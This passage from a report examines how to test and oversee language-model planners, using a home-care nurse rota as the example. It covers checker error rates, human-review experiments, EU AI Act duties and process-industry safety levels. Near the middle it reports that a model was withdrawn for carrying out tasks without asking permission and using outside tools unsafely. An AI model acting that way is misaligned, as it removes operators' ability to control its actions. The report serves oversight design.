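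The arithmetic also assumes that somebody marks the plans correctly. If the checker that approves the plans also marks them in the test, every error it misses counts as a success. A person who knows the rules should mark at least a sample of the plans without seeing the checker's results.

### Repeated runs and the operator's own cases

Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often gave different answers to the same prompt. One good rota for a particular Monday is therefore weak evidence that the system can handle that Monday. Even ten good rotas in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% for that day. A service that expects the same situation every week should test that case many times.

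However, repeating the same test days can't replace testing on different ones. Suppose the 300 test plans come from 30 different days with ten runs each. If the system always succeeds on some kinds of day and always fails on others, the 300 plans amount to only 30 independent tests, and the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 9.5% instead of 1%. The service needs many different days to estimate its overall failure rate, and repeated runs of the important ones to find out whether a success was luck.

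The days should come from the service's own records, because success in one setting is a poor guide to success in another. Zhang and colleagues found that travel planners which divide the work among several specialised agents beat general-purpose agents by margins ranging from two or three percentage points to more than 80. The gain depended on the benchmark and on how much human knowledge the designers had built in, and these systems tended to transfer poorly between benchmarks.

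A random sample of days can also include too few of the days that matter most. If one day in ten is short-staffed, 300 random days will include about 30 of them, and success on all 30 would still be consistent with the system failing on 9.5% of short-staffed days. The service should test more of these days and report the results separately, so that success on easy days doesn't hide failures on short-staffed ones.

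Useful test cases for the nurses would include a day that uses exactly 210 minutes, a morning when A is ill, and a day that nobody can staff legally. Some requests should be unclear. Zhang and colleagues recommend not only scoring the final itinerary but also testing whether a system notices an ambiguity, asks a focused question, updates its plan consistently and declines when it should.

A service that makes 250 rotas a year would need 14 months to collect 300 live ones, so it will have to replay past days. It should use each day's records as they stood that morning. Archived records often contain later corrections, such as A's sick leave, which would give the planner information it won't have in use. After the replay, the service can run the system alongside the dispatcher for some weeks without using its plans. This would reveal problems that old records don't show, such as a request that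 arrives by phone and never reaches the system.

### What gets past a checker

Suppose a model writes 100 plans, of which 40 are invalid, and the checker misses 5% of invalid plans. The checker stops 38 invalid plans and lets two through. If it also accepts all 60 valid plans, the service receives 62 plans, of which two, or about 3.2%, break a rule.

As with a language-model judge, a checker's approval means less when the planner is weak. If a fraction q of the plans is invalid and the checker misses a fraction m of those, the share of invalid plans among those accepted is

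qm / (qm + 1 − q)

Requesting another plan after each rejection doesn't lower the share of accepted plans that are invalid, because each new attempt is as likely to be invalid as the last. Retrying is dangerous when no legal staffing plan exists for a day, because every proposal is then invalid. A checker that misses 5% of invalid plans has a 40% chance of accepting at least one in ten attempts. The system should stop after a few rejections and pass the problem to a solver or a person.

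These figures assume that the checker is equally likely to miss any error. In practice, the planner and the checker may share a mistake. Suppose the staff list wrongly shows that B is qualified to treat P3, and both programs read that list. If ten of the 40 invalid plans result from this entry, the checker will miss all ten, plus 5% of the other 30. On average, 11.5 of the 71.5 accepted plans (16%) are then invalid, five times the earlier share. If the checker were tested only on other kinds of error, its measured miss rate would still be 5%.

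A second checker helps only if it fails for different reasons. If it also misses 5% of errors, independently of the first, about one accepted plan in 600 is invalid. But if it reads the same faulty staff list, it lets through the same ten invalid plans, and 14% of accepted plans are still invalid. To make the second checker more independent, the service could take qualifications from the professional register instead of its own list, and have someone who didn't build the planner write the rules from the original regulations.

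The service can estimate the checker's miss rate by planting errors in good plans. It takes about 60 planted errors, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that the checker misses no more than 5%. The errors should resemble the ones the planner makes, since a checker that is excellent at finding overlong days may be useless at finding missing visits. A person should also examine a random sample of accepted plans. If 3.2% of accepted plans are invalid, a sample of 100 has a 96% chance of containing at least one invalid plan.

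### From an approved plan to a working day

A plan can pass every check and be wrong an hour later because the facts have changed. Zhang and colleagues stress that real travel depends on changing schedules, prices, room availability and opening hours, so an agent has to fetch and verify them. For the nurses, the system should record when it last confirmed each fact and, just before sending out the rota, check again that A and B are both at work. If it can't reach the staff list, it should report this instead of using yesterday's copy.

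Execution can also go wrong when the plan is right. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied an assistant that first writes a plan and then carries it out in a simulated environment. In 717 cases the plan met the highest standard, with every requirement and all the necessary details, but the assistant still produced the wrong result in 235 of them, almost a third. Nearly all of these failures involved a wrong detail, such as an incorrect booking value, or an action the system couldn't carry out. The assistant used GPT-3.5, an old model, so current ones should fail less often, but the result shows why approving a plan isn't enough. Yet *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

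Monitoring means comparing what happens with what the plan assumed, early enough to act. Suppose A can work 210 minutes and is due to visit P1 and then P3, with 90 minutes planned for each. P1's visit takes 130 minutes, which leaves A only 80 for P3, and nobody else is qualified to go. No valid plan remains, but a system that only looked for broken rules would raise no alarm until A passed 210 minutes, during P3's visit. A better monitor checks after every visit, or during one that is running late, whether the time already worked plus the time needed for the remaining visits exceeds the limit.

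The order of the visits affects how much replanning can fix. If A sees P3 first and that visit takes 130 minutes, she still can't fit in P1. But she can take P2, for a total of 190 minutes, and B can take P1 and P4, for a total of 150. All four patients get a visit, provided B hasn't already seen P2. When only one nurse can make a visit, scheduling it at the start of the day leaves more options for later, with no disadvantage in this example.

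Replanning should treat completed visits as fixed and change as few remaining visits as possible, because patients and nurses have already arranged their day around the old plan. The new plan must pass the same checks as the original, even when time is short and people are tempted to skip them, because errors are most likely then.

When the system has no plan to offer, the dispatcher needs to know why.

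- If a solver has proved that no valid plan exists, someone has to change a condition. The dispatcher might call in another qualified nurse or ask P3's family whether the visit can wait.
- If the search ran out of time or attempts, a valid plan may still exist, and a person or another program can look for it.
- If a fact is missing, such as whether A is at work, the dispatcher should find it out before anyone plans further.

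The service needs a safe fallback. A person could prepare a simple rota in advance, with spare time built in and a qualified nurse on call. Yesterday's rota may not be safe, since it may include a nurse who is now on leave. A robot's fallback may be to stop, but only where stopping is safe. For example, it can't simply switch off while holding something heavy above a person.

The last safeguard limits what the system can do without approval. OpenAI scrapped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model carried out tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. An instruction in the prompt is therefore a weak limit. A safer one is to give the planner an account that can save a draft rota but cannot publish it, edit the staff list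 or change the 210-minute limit. The service should also log the data, the model version, each rejection and each approval, so it can trace a bad plan to its cause.

### Do people catch faulty plans?

Many operators will rely on a person to approve each plan. Gaole He and colleagues tested how well this works with 248 people recruited online. Each participant completed six everyday tasks with a language-model assistant, whose initial plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan, some could correct the assistant as it carried out each step, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Participants earned a small bonus for every good plan and correct result.

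The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result, in per cent.

| Task (initial plan) | No involvement | Corrected steps only | Edited plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed) | 0 | 0 | 10 | 13 |
| Pay a credit-card bill (flawed) | 78 | 72 | 66 | 75 |
| Book a television repair (flawed) | 44 | 42 | 36 | 52 |
| Set alarms (sound) | 95 | 89 | 75 | 82 |
| Book flights (sound) | 98 | 91 | 92 | 90 |
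| Plan a trip to Japan (sound) | 6 | 23 | 3 | 22 |
| Average | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

Involving people made little difference on average, because they repaired some faults and introduced others. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Some participants who could edit the plan noticed this and split the step. But editing lowered the quality of all three sound plans, and in the alarm task it significantly reduced the share of correct results. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who could step in at that point did much better than those who couldn't. He et al. conclude that involving people in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning.

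He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. On the three tasks with flawed plans, trust matched the plan's quality in only 3% to 27% of cases, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve this. Some of these figures overstate the problem, because the study counted trust as misplaced whenever a plan fell short of the top grade. The flawed credit-card plan usually worked, so people who trusted it had some reason to. But the currency plan never produced a correct result for people who couldn't edit it, and 80% to 89% of them still trusted it.

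More recent studies, with better models, find similar weaknesses. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a way that caused no obvious failure. Participants often missed the hidden defects while highly confident. They ran general checks that couldn't have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. Similarly, a dispatcher who scrolls through a rota to check that every patient has a nurse would notice a missing visit, but not that B lacks the qualification to treat P3.

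### What helps reviewers, and what only reassures them

A natural remedy is to show reviewers more of what the system did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of this approach, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched websites to complete tasks such as working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money.

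In the first study, participants used an existing interface that listed the agent's steps, with summaries and screenshots. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium question ended with a wrong answer. One person ordering a pizza with side dishes believed a log entry saying that the agent had put three items in the basket, although the basket held two.

The researchers then designed a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, each linked to the relevant evidence. In the last study, every participant judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong.

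| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken when they found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when they missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new display because reviewers rejected two fewer correct answers. The new display made reviewers faster and more confident without helping them find more errors. The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but the rise in confidence is worrying. One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's own account, so if the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green tick.

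Reviewers also tended to accept an answer because the agent's approach seemed reasonable. In the second study, reviewers found the fewest errors when shown a flowchart of the process and the most when shown a list of requirements. A sensible outline can hide a mistake in one step. For example, "assign the regular patients first, then balance the hours" sounds fine even if the hours don't add up.

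Asking reviewers to think about a particular weakness looks more promising. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. One group reviewed the work without a prompt. Another had to pick a step and identify what the AI had assumed in choosing it. A third had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed, and a fourth had to answer both kinds of question.

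Asking about assumptions was the most effective way to reduce overreliance, and it didn't make the work feel more demanding. Combining it with the what-if question appeared to add nothing and may have been harmful. Participants still rated the what-if question as more helpful, so an operator shouldn't choose a review method by asking reviewers which one they like. Rotas have many more facts to check than writing tasks, so the service would have to test the method on its own plans.

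These results suggest a review screen different from the usual summary. It would show A's total minutes as calculated by a separate program, and B's qualifications as listed in the professional register. Before approving a plan, the dispatcher would answer one question about its assumptions, such as what it assumes about the nurse who visits P3. A tick would appear beside a rule only if a program had verified it against the original data. To measure how many faulty plans reviewers catch, the service could also occasionally plant one and withdraw it before it takes effect.

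Reviewing everything is rarely possible. Judgements with the new display took 221 seconds on average, so 1,000 plans a day would need about 61 hours of review. Reviewers would also miss some of the errors that get past a checker. If they catch 13 of every 24 errors, about one of the two invalid plans among the 62 accepted in the earlier example would still get through. They may miss more in practice, because half the answers in the experiment were wrong, and people who see one bad plan in 31 may pay less attention. Reviewers' time is better spent on the plans that would do most harm if they were wrong.

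### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, makes some of these safeguards mandatory for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life, and the supplier must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The Act sets no minimum percentage. A supplier could meet the requirement to give a figure by stating "95% accuracy" without saying whether it refers to individual constraints or whole plans, so the operator should ask.

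Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform employees before it uses a high-risk system at work. The experiments above suggest that an "approve" button alone would be poor evidence of effective oversight. A record of how many planted errors the reviewers caught would be much better.

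Whether a planner is high-risk depends on its use. The Act's list includes systems that assign tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, systems that set priorities for dispatching emergency services, and safety components in road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A rota program that gave difficult patients to A because her record suggested patience would probably be on the list. One that considered only working hours and formal qualifications is a less certain case, and the service would need legal advice. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile individuals. Holiday planners are generally not high-risk. A separate high-risk category covers AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, which could include a planner that guides a surgical robot.

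The EU has postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as assigning work and dispatching ambulances, and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The delay doesn't affect other laws, so a rota that exceeds the legal limit on working hours is already illegal, even if a language model wrote it.

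### A safety standard from the process industries

Industries that handle dangerous materials have long had to decide how reliable a safeguard must be. In chemical plants and refineries, the international standard IEC 61511 covers the automatic systems that bring a process to a safe state, for example by closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. The greater the risk a system has to reduce, the higher the safety integrity level (SIL) it must reach. For systems that rarely have to act, each level sets a range for the average probability that the system fails when needed. The last column applies the testing arithmetic from above to the upper end of each range and isn't part of the standard.

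| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Failure-free trials needed to show this with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Three hundred good plans are modest evidence by the standards of this industry. Passing 300 trials would not make a language model a SIL 2 device, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design, maintain and change the safety system.

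Under the standard, plant designers may not assume that the normal control system reduces a risk by more than a factor of ten, unless they build it to the standard's requirements for safety systems. They must also keep the safety system sufficiently independent of the normal one. Designers should treat a language model that schedules production as ordinary control equipment and assume that some of its plans will be wrong. The safety system should close the valve when the pressure is too high, whatever the schedule requires.

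### Matching the evidence to the cost of error

The scheme below is this report's own synthesis and doesn't come from any law, standard or study. It grades actions instead of whole systems, because one planner may do some things that are easy to undo and others that aren't. An operator should first decide how many bad plans it could tolerate over some period. The number of failure-free test plans it needs is then about

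3 × (plans made in that period) ÷ (bad plans tolerated in that period)

A service that makes 250 rotas a year and could accept one undetected illegal rota every two years would need about 1,500 test rotas. The test should cover the whole process, including the checker, and count only the bad plans that would have been issued.

| If a bad plan gets through | Example | Evidence before use | Safeguards in use | What the system may do alone |
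|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little harm, easy to undo | Draft of a weekend trip | A few dozen of the operator's own cases | Current opening hours and prices; the user can see the sources | Suggest plans |
| Real cost, but people can correct it in time | Next month's staff rota | The number of clean tests from the formula, with extra hard cases and repeated runs | A programmed check for every hard constraint; samples of accepted plans; a prepared fallback | Make changes within fixed limits; a person approves the rest |
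| High cost, hard to undo once begun | Shipping expensive equipment; sending a nurse to a patient today | All of the above, plus replayed past cases and a period alongside the existing process | Independent data for the checks; monitoring at each step; a solver or expert for failed cases | Prepare the action; a trained person approves it |
| Possible injury or permanent loss | Dispatching ambulances; moving a robot near people; running a chemical process | All of the above, plus proof that separate safeguards meet the sector's standard | An independent safety system that works even when the plan is wrong | Act only inside limits that the safety system enforces |

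An operator who can't run the required number of tests can automate fewer plans, improve the checks or make the action easier to undo. For example, publishing the rota a week earlier gives the nurses time to report mistakes, which moves some errors from the third row to the second.

The home-care service would use several rows at once. The system could swap P2 and P4 between the nurses without approval if the change was for next week and both nurses stayed under 210 minutes. The same swap an hour before the visits would need the dispatcher's approval. Any change to who treats P3 would always need that approval and a check against the professional register, because an unqualified nurse could injure her. If the service later replaces the language model, edits the prompt or connects a new staff database, it should repeat the tests for every action the change could affect, because the earlier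 results came from a different system.
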